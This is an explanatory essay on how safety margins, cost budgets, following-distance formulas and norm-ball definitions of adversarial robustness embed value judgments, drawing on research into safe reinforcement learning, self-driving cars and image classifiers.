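| Position of the robot | Any entry costs 1 | Cost grows with depth | Cost grows with depth squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the way in | 25 steps | 250 steps | 2,500 steps |
| Halfway in | 25 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
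| At the centre | 25 steps | 25 steps | 25 steps |

Under the squared cost, a robot could stay a tenth of the way into the hazard for all 1,000 steps of a run and use only 10 of its 25 units. This is reasonable for a patch of heat that gets worse towards the middle, but the edge of a hole in the floor may be as dangerous as the centre. CRAX also contains square hazards whose cost is the same anywhere inside, and its hardest navigation level mixes them with round ones. A robot there incurs the full cost for clipping the corner of a square hazard but very little for grazing a round one.

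### Vases, people and averages

In their experiments, Ray and colleagues combined all the safety requirements into one constraint, with a cost of 1 for an unsafe step "regardless of source". A robot that knocks a vase incurs the same cost as one that runs into a gremlin, or one that does both in the same step. Safety Gym contains no people, but if a designer added a person as another object under this rule, bumping into the person would incur the same cost as bumping into a vase.

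In constrained reinforcement learning, a designer can instead give each kind of cost its own budget, and Safety Gym reports the costs separately as well as together. With a budget of 25 for vases and 0 for people, avoiding vases would not offset hitting a person. The designer can also leave an object out of the costs. At the first level of the Goal task, Safety-Gymnasium assigns a cost to eight hazards but not to the one vase in the room. At the second level there are ten vases, and touching them incurs a cost, so the robot has a reason to avoid vases only at that level, even though they are equally fragile at both.

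The budget also applies to the average cost across runs. A robot that stays out of hazards in 39 runs and spends all 1,000 steps of the fortieth in one has an average cost of 25, the same as a robot that spends 25 steps in a hazard every run. Someone might accept either pattern if the hazard is a wet floor, but if it is radiation, the one long exposure could be much worse. Ray and colleagues mention other constraints researchers use, including limits on the probability of a high total cost and limits on the average cost of the worst runs. To use these, a designer has to decide what total is too high or how many of the runs count as the worst.

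All three benchmarks use a cost budget of 25. Ji and colleagues used it in 2023, and Tomilin and colleagues made it the default in 2026, although many of their costs depend on depth. How long a robot can behave unsafely within this budget also depends on the length of a time step. In CRAX, a simple rolling robot takes a step every 0.008 seconds and a four-legged one every 0.05 seconds. At a cost of 1 per step, the budget allows the rolling robot 0.2 seconds of unsafe behaviour and the four-legged one 1.25 seconds.

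In CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues set each robot's speed limit at 100%, 75% or 50% of the speed that an unconstrained robot of the same type reaches. At the easiest level, the limit is 2.62 m/s for the four-legged robot and 0.74 m/s for a one-legged hopper. Setting limits this way makes the tasks comparably difficult, but the danger to a person in the robot's way depends on its actual speed and weight.

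The benchmarks can still do their main job, which is comparing algorithms. Ray and colleagues explicitly leave the budget to the human designer, and users can change the cost formulas in Safety-Gymnasium. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fully covered constraints involving people who work alongside AI. The risk is that an engineer building a real robot copies the radius, the pooled cost and the budget of 25, and treats "within budget" as "safe". When Tomilin and colleagues tried budgets of 15, 25 and 35, lowering the budget from 25 to 15 reduced reward much more than raising it to 35 increased it, so a company would also have a commercial reason not to choose the lower budget.

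### Staying out of the failure set

Some hazards call for a rule that the machine must never break. Zhao and colleagues contrast soft constraints, which limit the number of crashes, with hard constraints, under which a robot must never crash into a pedestrian.

For a hard constraint, the designer specifies a failure set, which contains the unacceptable states, and a margin function ℓ that is positive outside the set and negative inside it. The usual choice for ℓ is signed distance, which is the distance to the set's edge for states outside it and minus that distance for states inside. For a round obstacle of radius 0.5 m, a robot 2 m from the centre has a margin of 1.5 m, and one 0.2 m from the centre has a margin of −0.3 m.

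A positive margin now does not guarantee safety later. Suppose a robot is 1 m from a wall, is moving straight towards it at 2 m/s, and can slow down by at most 1 m/s every second. It needs v²/2a = 2 m to stop, so it will hit the wall whatever it does. If it were moving at 1 m/s, it could stop 0.5 m from the wall.

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability is a method for finding the states from which a machine can still avoid failure. It gives each state x a value

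V(x) = sup over policies of [ the smallest ℓ(xₜ) at any time t along the trajectory from x ]

For each policy, the method records the margin at the moment when the machine comes closest to failure or goes deepest into it. V is the "sup" of these margins, meaning the highest value that policies can reach or approach. In the wall example, V is −1 m at the higher speed, if we imagine the robot continuing through the wall until it stops, and +0.5 m at the lower speed.

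Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, give the equivalent step-by-step equation

V(x) = min{ ℓ(x), max over actions a of V(f(x, a)) }

where f(x, a) is the state that follows x after action a. The machine is only as safe as the worse of its present margin and the best future it can still choose. A safety filter can then let the robot follow its ordinary policy while V is positive and take over when V reaches zero.

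In this exact form, the set of safe states depends only on where the failure set lies and how the machine moves. Suppose a best policy exists from each state. If V(x) ≥ 0, the smallest margin under that policy is at least zero, so the machine never enters the failure set. Conversely, if some policy keeps the machine out forever, its smallest margin is at least zero, and so is V(x). Because this argument uses only the sign of ℓ, a designer could measure the margin in metres or kilometres, cube it, or replace it with +1 outside the failure set and −1 inside, and would get the same safe states.

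The argument that distances in safety methods are value-laden doesn't fully apply to exact reachability calculations. The tidying robot's preference between two outcomes reversed when its designer switched from metres to kilometres, but an exact reachability calculation doesn't have to weigh one hazard against another. Its value judgment is all in the failure set, because someone still has to decide whether that set includes scratching a table or frightening a child. The method then treats everything in the set as equally forbidden.

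### When the size of the margin matters

Most working systems depart from the exact calculation, and the size of the margin then starts to matter.

Engineers often make the filter take over before V reaches zero, say when it falls below 0.3. Suppose the margin is the smaller of the distance to a person and the distance to a vase, both in metres. The robot then has to be able to stay at least 30 cm from each. If the designer multiplies the vase's distance by ten, the failure set stays the same, but the robot can pass as close as 3 cm to the vase. The margin's scale now encodes the designer's judgment that a person should have ten times as much clearance as a vase.

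Discounting, which reduces the influence of later events, also makes a difference. For problems too large to solve exactly, Nakamura and colleagues use a discounted equation with a factor γ below 1:

V(x) = (1 − γ)ℓ(x) + γ · min{ ℓ(x), max over actions a of V(f(x, a)) }

Suppose a robot is 20 cm outside a hazard but will unavoidably be 1 cm inside it at the next step and stay there. With γ = 0.9, the state's value is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × (−0.01) = +0.011, so the calculation wrongly classes the state as safe. If the designer assigns −1 to every state inside the hazard, the value is −0.88 and the classification is correct. Raising γ to 0.99 also corrects it. Switching from metres to kilometres would not, because it shrinks both margins equally, and the classification depends on the size of the margins inside the hazard relative to those outside.

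Errors in a learned value function matter more where the margin is nearly flat. If V is in metres and the error is at most 0.01, the filter can mistake safe for unsafe only when the true value is within 1 cm of zero. If the designer cubes the margin, V is cubed as well, and the same error can cause a mistake up to about 21 cm from zero. Nakamura and colleagues train a margin function on images labelled safe or unsafe, because the distance to a failure such as spilling a bag of sweets is hard to write down.

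The size of the margin also matters when failure is unavoidable. The safety policy picks the action with the highest V, which may mean choosing what to hit. Suppose a robot must overlap either a person's position by 2 cm or a vase's by 5 cm. Signed distance gives −0.02 for the person and −0.05 for the vase, so the robot hits the person. If the designer multiplies the person's margin by ten, the robot hits the vase instead. The two margin functions have the same failure set and the same safe states, and a test that covered only avoidable collisions might never reveal the difference.

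### Limiting the speed of approach

Control barrier functions handle hazards by limiting how fast a machine may use up its margin. If h is positive in the safe region and λ is a positive constant, the machine may only take actions for which

rate of change of h ≥ −λh

As h approaches zero, the permitted rate of approach also falls to zero, so the machine doesn't cross the boundary. The designer has to choose h so that some action always satisfies the rule. A vehicle heading for an obstacle may already be going too fast to stop, so Zhao and colleagues include both distance and speed of approach in their version of h.

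Suppose a simple robot can change its speed instantly and must stay at least 0.5 m from a person. With h = distance − 0.5 and λ = 1 per second, it may approach at up to 1.5 m/s from 2 m away and at up to 0.1 m/s from 0.6 m. If the designer uses h³ instead, the safe region is the same, but the maximum speed falls to a third, because h³ changes 3h² times as fast as h. The robot stops in time under either choice, but the person may well prefer the slower approach, while someone waiting for a delivery may prefer the faster one.

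When the rule forbids a planned action, the controller typically substitutes the nearest permitted one. The distance between actions depends on units, as the tidying robot's distance did. Slowing down by 2 m/s counts as a smaller change than turning 10 degrees, but a larger one if the controller measures the turn in radians (about 0.17). Ray and colleagues warn that such methods can be sensitive to how designers represent actions, and suggest using a scale on which equal distances take equal energy. That removes the dependence on arbitrary units, but passengers may care more about being thrown sideways than about energy.

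Hard constraints need not make a robot much less useful. In Safety Gym, Zhao and colleagues' method had no safety violations and earned about 95% as much reward as leading safe reinforcement learning methods. Their guarantees apply to robots and obstacles modeled as circles on a flat surface, with limits on speed and turning.

### A safe following distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety applies similar reasoning to self-driving cars. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). For a car following another in the same lane, the minimum gap is

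d_min = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B

or zero if this is negative. v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, and a is its greatest acceleration during that time. The rear car then brakes at b or harder, while the front car brakes at B at most.

The formula covers the case where the front car brakes as hard as it can while the rear car speeds up until it responds. The first two terms are the distance the rear car travels before braking, and the third is its braking distance from that higher speed. The last term subtracts the front car's braking distance.

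Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The rear car takes 0.5 s to respond, accelerating at 2 m/s² during that time, and the front car can brake at up to 8 m/s². The rear car covers 10.25 m and reaches 21 m/s before it starts to brake.

| Distance | Rear car brakes at 4 m/s² | Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Rear car, before braking | 10.25 m | 10.25 m |
| Rear car, while braking | 55.1 m | 36.75 m |
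| Front car, while braking | 25 m | 25 m |
| Minimum gap | 40.4 m | 22.0 m |

Assuming that the car brakes at 6 m/s² rather than 4 m/s² nearly halves the gap. Physics limits how hard a car can brake, but both figures may be well within that limit. Relying on the higher figure means being willing to throw the passengers forward harder and give the driver behind less time to react. The lower figure uses more road, so a lane of 5 m cars carries about 1,590 cars an hour instead of 2,670.

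The formula also depends on an assumption about the other driver. If the front car hits a stationary lorry and stops dead, it has no braking distance, so the rear car needs another 25 m. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety is designed to ensure that a car following its rules never causes a crash, not to rule out every crash of this kind, so its failure set depends on an idea of blame. The proposal leaves the numerical values to regulation.

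### What is reasonably foreseeable

In 2022, the engineering association IEEE published IEEE 2846, a standard that covers these assumptions about the "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour of other road users. For common driving situations, it lists the kinds of behaviour that a safety model has to assume limits for, such as how hard the car in front may brake or how fast a neighbouring car may move sideways. It doesn't set the limits, so two manufacturers could both follow the standard and use different values of B.

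Calling a behaviour reasonably foreseeable involves deciding how rare a danger must be before a car may ignore it, which is a form of inductive risk. Engineers can estimate how often drivers brake harder than 8 m/s², but how often is acceptable is a value judgment. The working group that wrote the standard drew heavily on industry. Jack Weast of Intel, which owned Mobileye, chaired it, and Waymo, which operates self-driving taxis, took part. These companies know a great deal about braking and traffic, but they also benefit when their cars can drive closer together, while pedestrians and other drivers bear some of the risk.

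Assuming the worst about everything is impractical. In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019), Koopman, Osyk and Weast found that allowing for worst-case variation and uncertainty in the following-distance formula can greatly reduce what a car is permitted to do. Braking depends on the state of the vehicle, the slope and curve of the road, and the grip of the surface, any of which may change partway through a stop. In the example above, the gap has to be about 206 m if the rear car might reach ice just as it starts to brake, and so slow at only 1 m/s², while the front car still has a dry road. A car that always left that much space would be of little use on a busy road, and other drivers would keep moving into the gap.

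Koopman, Osyk and Weast also extended the formula to cover collisions partway through braking. The original compares where the two cars stop, so it can miss a crash when the rear car is faster and brakes harder. Suppose the rear car travels at 30 m/s and brakes immediately at 9 m/s², and the front car travels at 20 m/s and brakes at 3 m/s². The rear car needs 50 m to stop and the front car 67 m, so the formula gives a minimum gap of zero. But if the cars were a few metres apart, the rear car would hit the front one almost at once.

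### Do physics and public standards settle the matter?

Defenders of such margins can reply that the judgment is at least visible. Every symbol in the following-distance formula has a physical meaning, so a regulator who thinks 6 m/s² is too optimistic can put in 4 m/s² and see that the gap grows by 18 m. Critics can also find errors in the formula itself, as Koopman, Osyk and Weast did. This openness is a clear improvement on a budget of 25 whose meaning depends on the length of a simulator's time step. In a related argument for constraints, Ray and colleagues suggest that a rule such as not hitting people is more likely to carry over from one task to another if it is separate from the reward. A separate rule is probably also easier for outsiders to inspect.

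The reply is persuasive where the harm has a well-understood physical cause and the numbers are public. IEEE 2846 meets these conditions only in part, because outsiders can learn from it which assumptions to ask about, but not their values. If a manufacturer keeps its braking figures secret, other road users can't check whether its cars leave enough room. Physics can also show how a given margin affects journey time and the chance of a crash, but not how to weigh a shorter journey against a slightly higher chance of a crash.

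The reply is weaker for harms that have no simple physical formula. A warehouse robot that passes 40 cm behind someone may be in no danger of hitting them and still make them anxious all day. A public standard could set a minimum distance for this too, but the committee would have to ask the people who work there, because it couldn't calculate the number from the robot's braking distance.

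## How norm balls define a small change to an input

People who test image classifiers have to decide how far an image may change while its label must stay the same. They can't start from physics, as engineers can when working out a safe following distance between cars. Most of them use a norm ball of radius ε around the original image, under one of the ℓp norms (ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞).

### Adversarial examples and robust error

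An adversarial example is an input designed to make a classifier give a wrong answer. In the best-known kind, an attacker starts from a photograph that the classifier labels correctly and alters the pixels so slightly that people see no difference, yet the label changes.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, start from a broader definition. They assume a labelling oracle O, the source of correct labels, which in practice is a group of people. An attacker's input x* is adversarial whenever the classifier's label f(x*) differs from O(x*). An automatic search can't use this definition, because someone would have to look at every candidate image. Most researchers therefore work with two conditions that a computer can check:

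f(x*) ≠ f(x) and ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε

Here x is an image that the classifier gets right. The oracle has dropped out, on the assumption that people would give every image in the ball the same label as x. The robust error of a classifier is then

L_ε(f) = E[ max over ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε of 1{f(x + Δ) ≠ y} ]

where E is the average over images, y is the correct label of x, Δ is the change to the image, and 1{…} equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. A single bad point anywhere in the ball makes the whole image count as a failure. Robust accuracy is one minus robust error.

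Researchers adopted ℓp norms largely because they are convenient. An attack may run the classifier thousands of times, and *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar, 2019) points out that nobody can ask a person at every step whether the picture still looks the same. A computer can calculate an ℓp norm almost instantly. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) adds that these norms require no knowledge of the task and make projection easy. Projection means moving an image from outside the ball to the nearest point in it. Under ℓ∞ with a radius of 8/255, the program cuts any larger change in a colour channel back to 8/255. A standard attack alternates between small steps that increase the classifier's error and projections that keep the image in the ball.

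Simple shapes also help with certification, which means proving that no image in the ball changes the label. An ℓ∞ ball is a box in which each number ranges over an interval, and a program can use those intervals to compute a range for the result of each step in the network. If one step computes 2a − b, with a between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, the result must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. The proof is complete if the lowest possible final score for the correct label is above the highest possible final score for every other label. No comparable shortcut exists when a person's opinion decides which images belong to the set.

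### Two small changes to one photograph

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, which usually run from 0 to 1. Suppose one attacker brightens every colour channel by 8/255, and another turns a single pixel from black to white:

| Change | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every channel brighter by 8/255 | 150,528 | 4,722 | 12.2 | 0.03 |
| One pixel from black to white | 3 | 3 | 1.7 | 1 |

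The white pixel is about 32 times larger a change than the brightening when measured by ℓ∞, but about seven times smaller when measured by ℓ2. An ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 therefore contains the brightened picture and excludes the one with the white pixel, while an ℓ2 ball of radius 3 contains the picture with the white pixel and excludes the brightened one, even though a person would give both pictures the original label.

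Other harmless changes are very large under every norm. Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, notes that a slight shift or rotation can produce a large ℓp distance even though people can hardly see it. An extreme case is a picture of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, that is moved sideways by one pixel. Every pixel value changes by 1, so the shifted picture is as far from the original as any two images of that size can be.

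A change with a small norm can also alter what an image depicts. Tramèr and colleagues replaced the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, a change with an ℓ2 norm of 19. This is the same norm as brightening every channel of a 224 by 224 image by about 12.5/255. ℓp norms ignore where in the picture a change falls, whereas people give some features more weight when they judge similarity, and in this photograph they focus on the bird.

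### Errors of sensitivity and invariance

A classifier makes a sensitivity error when a change to the input changes the classifier's label but not the correct label. It makes an invariance error when the change alters the correct label but the classifier's label stays the same. Robust error is meant to measure sensitivity errors, but if the norm ball contains an image with a different correct label, a classifier has to mislabel that image to count as robust.

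Tramèr and colleagues trace the problem to distance-oracle misalignment, where the oracle is the labeling people would give. A distance is aligned with the oracle if every image x is nearer to all images with its own label than to any image with another label. Let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest change to x that changes the label people give it. When the distance is misaligned at x, some image with the same label as x lies farther away than ε*(x), so any ball around x that includes this image also includes one with a different label.

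Suppose the pineapple picture is the nearest relabelled image to the goldfinch, so that ε* is 19. Brightening the 224 by 224 goldfinch photograph by 20/255 changes it by an ℓ2 distance of 30, and people still see a goldfinch. A ball of radius 15 excludes the brightened photograph, so a classifier can mislabel it without lowering its robustness score. A ball of radius 31 contains both pictures, so the classifier scores as robust only if it labels the pineapple a goldfinch.

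*Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) describes an extreme case, a classifier that gives every input the same label. No attacker can change its answer, so it never makes a sensitivity error, but it is useless. A more realistic example in the paper is a classifier of handwritten digits that first turns every pixel darker than mid-grey to black and every lighter one to white. This removes most small changes before they reach the network, which makes the classifier very robust under ℓ∞. But it also removes dark grey strokes that someone has added to turn a 1 into a 4, so the network still receives an image of a 1.

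### The study of handwritten digits

Tramèr and colleagues looked for invariance errors in real models using MNIST, a dataset of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits. MNIST was then the only image dataset on which researchers had trained models to withstand large ℓp changes, and some considered the problem nearly solved for MNIST.

Their program searched the training images of other digits for the closest match to a test digit, allowing small rotations, shifts, shears and changes of size. For ℓ0, it sorted the differing pixels into clusters and tried to keep only the clusters that turned, for example, an 8 into a 3. For ℓ∞, it moved every pixel towards the other digit by at most ε. One of the researchers also edited 50 test digits by hand within the same kind of limits. Forty people then labelled a mix of altered and unaltered digits. An alteration counted as successful if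 at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

| Alteration | Share of digits with a new label |
|---|---|
| ℓ0, automated | 55% |
| ℓ∞ radius 0.3, automated | 21% |
| ℓ∞ radius 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| ℓ∞ radius 0.4, automated | 37% |
| ℓ∞ radius 0.4, by hand | 88% |

The successful ℓ0 alterations changed about 26 of the 784 pixels on average. All the evaluators agreed on 98 of the 100 untouched digits, so carelessness doesn't explain the new labels.

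One of the models had a certificate, a proof by its developers that for 87% of test images it gives the correct label and no change within an ℓ∞ radius of 0.4 can alter that label. On the 100 automatically generated examples at that radius, the model gave the digit's original label 96% of the time, but its label matched the one people gave the altered digit only about 60% of the time (the paper gives both 60% and 63%). On the hand-made examples, the match was 12%, close to the 10% expected from random guessing. The proof is correct, but it guarantees only that the model's label stays the same, and after these changes the original label is often wrong.

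The 12% figure reflects what a person can achieve through a deliberate attack, and is a poor guide to how often such images would occur by accident. A radius of 0.4 is also very large. A black pixel (0) can rise to 0.4 and a white one (1) can fall to 0.6, which leaves a fifth of the original contrast. At a radius of 0.5, an attacker could turn every digit into the same grey square.

More worryingly, the comparison between models suggests that training for robustness made invariance errors more common. On automatically generated examples at radius 0.4 that people had relabelled, an undefended network matched the new labels 51% of the time. Binary-ABS, which has a robust accuracy of 60% at that radius, matched them 8% of the time. When Tramèr and colleagues trained a series of networks to withstand larger and larger changes, the networks matched people's labels less often as the radius grew.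 Even networks trained for radii below 0.1 did worse than the undefended one.

Tramèr and colleagues use a simplified task to explain why such models still do well on ordinary test images. The first number of each input is +0.5 or −0.5, and its sign is the true label. The second number is +1 or −1, and in the collected data it happens to have the same sign as the first nearly every time. A classifier that uses only the second number is almost always right on those data. No change of up to 0.99 can alter its output, but a change of just over 0.5 can flip the true label. Similarly, the number of bright pixels in an MNIST image predicts fairly well whether the digit is an 8, although it presumably would not for digits in general. Training on rotated and shifted copies reduced the models' reliance on such coincidences, but with large radii they still did worse than the undefended network.

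Researchers use smaller radii for photographs. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which an ℓ∞ change of 16/255 made a cat look like the print on a shower curtain. They also cite work in which changes of 25/255 reliably misled people about the tiny photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset. The usual radius for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, where the label probably changes much less often.

### What the proof about aligned distances shows

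Tramèr and colleagues also prove in Lemma 4 that building a distance aligned with the oracle is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly. The proof shows how to build a perfect classifier from such a distance, and vice versa.

Suppose a designer has an aligned distance for handwritten digits. The designer can then classify any new image without error by comparing it with ten correctly labelled images, one of each digit, and giving it the label of the nearest. If the new image is a 7, for example, every other 7 is nearer to it under the aligned distance than any image that isn't a 7, so the nearest of the ten must be the 7.

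Now suppose the designer has a perfect classifier f instead. Define

d(x, x′) = 0 if f(x) = f(x′), and 1 otherwise

One distance function assigns 0 to any two images with the same label and 1 to any other pair, so it is aligned. It is a pseudometric because two different images of a 7 are at distance 0.

The lemma is less discouraging than it first appears, because alignment is a much stronger condition than matching human perception. A 4 whose top is almost closed can look nearly identical to a 9, while two people's 4s may look quite different. An aligned distance must still put the two 4s closer together than the 4 and the 9, so even a perfect measure of how similar images look to people would be misaligned.

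A robustness test also requires only a ball around each test image in which the correct label stays the same, which is a weaker condition than alignment. Any norm can provide such a ball if the radius is small enough, but the ball leaves out many harmless changes, such as the one-pixel shift of the stripes.

The lemma also doesn't rule out useful approximations. A distance that picks the right one of the ten example digits for 95% of images gives a classifier that is 95% accurate, and researchers can build classifiers that accurate. The models in the MNIST study labelled 99% of unaltered digits correctly. But an approximate distance can't offer a guarantee against an attacker, who can search for images among the 5% it gets wrong.

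### Distances based on human perception

One alternative to a norm is to ask people which altered images look most like the original. Salamati and colleagues designed an attack in which a program generates at most 20 altered images at a time, a participant picks the ones that look closest to the original, and the program uses those to generate the next batch. About ten questions were enough to find a misclassified image, even against networks trained to withstand ℓ∞ changes. Participants made similar choices, which sometimes differed from the ranking by an ℓp norm. But training a network this way would take far more answers than people could give.

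Other researchers let a neural network stand in for the people. Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity, or LPIPS, runs two images through a trained classifier and compares what happens inside it:

d(x₁, x₂) = ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖₂

φ(x) is a long vector of the outputs of the network's layers, rescaled so that large layers don't dominate. LPIPS thus measures the distance between a network's representations of two images, as the cosine distance between embeddings does. The original version also weights the outputs to fit people's similarity judgments. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, use the unweighted version to define a neural perceptual threat model, in which an attacker may use any image within a fixed LPIPS distance of the original.

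In a test of how well LPIPS distance matches human vision, online workers saw pairs of images for one second each and said whether they were the same or different. The workers gave about 14,000 answers, covering seven kinds of attack at three strengths. The average LPIPS distance for each attack had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of "different" answers. Because this correlation uses averages, it shows that LPIPS ranks attacks well by how noticeable they are, but it is weaker evidence about any single image.

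Training against LPIPS-bounded attacks also gave broader protection. Laidlaw and colleagues tested networks on photographs from 100 classes and counted an image as a success only if the network withstood all five other attacks on it, including recolouring and slight warping. A network trained on ℓ∞ attacks scored 0.5%, one trained on ℓ2 attacks scored 12.3%, and one trained on LPIPS-bounded attacks scored 32.5%, although it had seen none of the five in training. The LPIPS-trained network's accuracy on unaltered photographs was 72.6%, compared with 89.1% for a normal network, and fell to 2.4% under their strongest LPIPS-bounded attack. In this version, φ came from the network being trained, so which images counted as "within ε" changed as the network learned.

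Since LPIPS relies on a neural network, attackers can fool it too. In *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, Ghildyal and Liu (2023) used 12,227 sets of three images, each with a reference and two distorted copies. For every set, people had agreed unanimously on which copy was closer to the reference. Ghildyal and Liu then tried to make the distance function rank that copy as the farther one by altering it in ways they judged imperceptible. The last column below counts the sets on which each distance agreed with people and the attack failed.

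| Distance | Agreed with people | Still agreed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 80% | 61% |
| LPIPS (AlexNet version) | 92% | 20% |
| LPIPS (VGG version) | 90% | 11% |
| DISTS, another learned distance | 91% | 72% |

LPIPS matched human judgment better than ℓ2 before the attack but much worse after it. Some changes nobody can see therefore have a large LPIPS distance and fall outside the ball, so a robustness test based on LPIPS would never try them. DISTS did better than ℓ2 both before and after the attack, so a learned distance need not be this fragile. However, in a different attack that altered a single pixel, DISTS lost 67% of its correct judgments and ℓ2 lost 43%.

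### Weighting directions by whether they change the label

LPIPS and its successors aim to measure how different two images look. DreamSim, which Muthukumar and colleagues describe as the leading distance of this kind, starts from large vision models and adjusts them to fit a large collection of human similarity judgments. Their own proposal, Projected Displacement, aims instead to measure how far a change goes towards a different label:

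d_PD(x, δ) = max over unsafe directions u of max(⟨δ, u⟩, 0) / g(x, u)

A direction u is unsafe if moving far enough along it changes the correct label. The change δ moves x a distance ⟨δ, u⟩ in that direction, and g(x, u) is how far x can move before the label changes. Nobody knows the true unsafe directions, so the practical version uses the directions from x to training images with other labels and sets g to half the distance to each image.

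Suppose the only training image with another label lies 10 units east of x, so g is 5. A change of 4 units to the east has a Projected Displacement of 0.8, and one of 6 units has 1.2, which is above the usual threshold of 1. A change of 4 units to the north or west has a Projected Displacement of 0. An ℓ2 ball would include either all three 4-unit changes or none of them. Muthukumar and colleagues ran experiments on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, using 50 examples of every other class, which gives 49,950 directions for each image.

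Projected Displacement has been compared with other distances, including ℓ∞ and DreamSim, on 150 common corruptions, such as blur, noise, fog and compression, most of which leave the object recognisable. Under ℓ∞, many of these corruptions were as large as the difference between two photographs from different classes, so any threshold that excluded a change of class also excluded a lot of harmless blur and noise. Under both Projected Displacement and DreamSim, a threshold could separate most of the corruptions from changes of class. Projected Displacement needs no large vision models or new human judgments of similarity, and its convex balls make projection easier than with DreamSim.

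The test was fairly easy because each change of class replaced the whole photograph with another one. Pasting a pineapple over a goldfinch and leaving the rest of the picture unchanged is a harder case, since there may be no training image in exactly that direction. The factor of one half is also a rule of thumb, based on the guess that a photograph of a dog doesn't become one of a lorry until at least halfway along the line between them.

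Muthukumar and colleagues prove that, given the exact unsafe directions and distances, a perfect classifier is robust at every image up to a threshold of 1, so stability and correctness no longer conflict. But anyone who knew those directions and distances would already know the correct label of every image, which is roughly what Lemma 4 implies. The practical version relies on the training labels instead, so their quality limits how good it can be.

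### Robustness scores and exponential misalignment

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks classifiers mainly by robust accuracy in norm balls. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) gives RobustBench scores for CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. A standard network that labels about 95% of unaltered images correctly has a robust accuracy of 0%, while a network from 2023 reaches 71.07%. On ImageNet at the larger radius of 16/255, the best of six models that Muthukumar and colleagues tested scored 25%.

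The ranking of models depends on the distance used. Removing changes with a high Projected Displacement from the ℓ∞ ball raised the best model's score to 32%. The last-ranked model rose from 4% to 17%, overtaking one that rose from 5% to 13%. Some of the improvement may come from a weaker attack, because the attack was adapted from an existing ℓ∞ attack instead of being designed for the new set.

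Salvatore and colleagues offer a geometric explanation of why adversarial examples are so hard to eliminate. For each class, they study the set of all images that a network assigns to it with more than 90% confidence. They start from random noise, adjust it until the network is confident, and repeat this many times to collect a sample. Then they estimate the number of dimensions the sample occupies with the participation ratio:

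(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_D²)

The λ's are the sample's variances along its main axes. If images vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 10. For CIFAR-10, whose images consist of 3,072 numbers, the ratio is about 10 for natural photographs of one class and about 3,060 for a standard network's set.

A set that extends in nearly every direction passes close to almost every image, so an attacker needs only a small change to reach it. In a simplified model of the geometry, the average squared distance from a random image to such a set is about 50, compared with about 500 for a set of few dimensions. Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had sets of fewer dimensions, but even the most robust had a ratio of about 250. Nearly all the images in these sets look like noise to people, although a few recognisable dogs, deer and horses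 appeared in the lowest-dimensional sets of the most robust networks.

Salvatore and colleagues call the gap exponential misalignment because volume typically grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The human and network figures are not quite comparable, because the human figure comes from photographs. People would also recognise a cat under a thin layer of any noise, so the full set of images they would call a cat extends in all 3,072 directions too, though not very far in most of them. Neither the correlation with robustness nor the finding that networks confidently label noise as cats depends on this comparison.

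Attackers can also change an image heavily while keeping the network's original label. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) alters images until they look like coloured noise. On CIFAR-10, the attacked network still gave every image its original label at an ℓ2 distance of 16, while a second network not used in the attack recognised about 49%. A pilot with five people also found a gap, but the sample was too small to measure it well. Adversarial training (training on attacked images) did not make a network more resistant, which is unsurprising because robust accuracy in a small ball doesn't depend on what a network does far outside it.

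### Whose labels, which mistakes and which attackers

Every version of robust error takes some labels as the truth. For MNIST, these came from ordinary people, and the 70% rule determined when an ambiguous digit had changed. Borji argued in 2022 that the truth should come from experts or physical measurements rather than the average person. The difference could be serious for medical images, because online workers who glance at two X-rays for a second may call them the same when a radiologist would see that only one shows a hairline fracture. A perceptual ball fitted to the workers' answers would require the classifier to give both X-rays the same label.

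Robust error also counts every mistake equally. If a car's classifier mislabels an altered stop sign, the score is the same whether it labels the sign as give-way or as a speed limit. A designer could replace the 1 in the formula with a separate penalty for each type of mistake, but with 1,000 classes they would have to choose 999,000 penalties.

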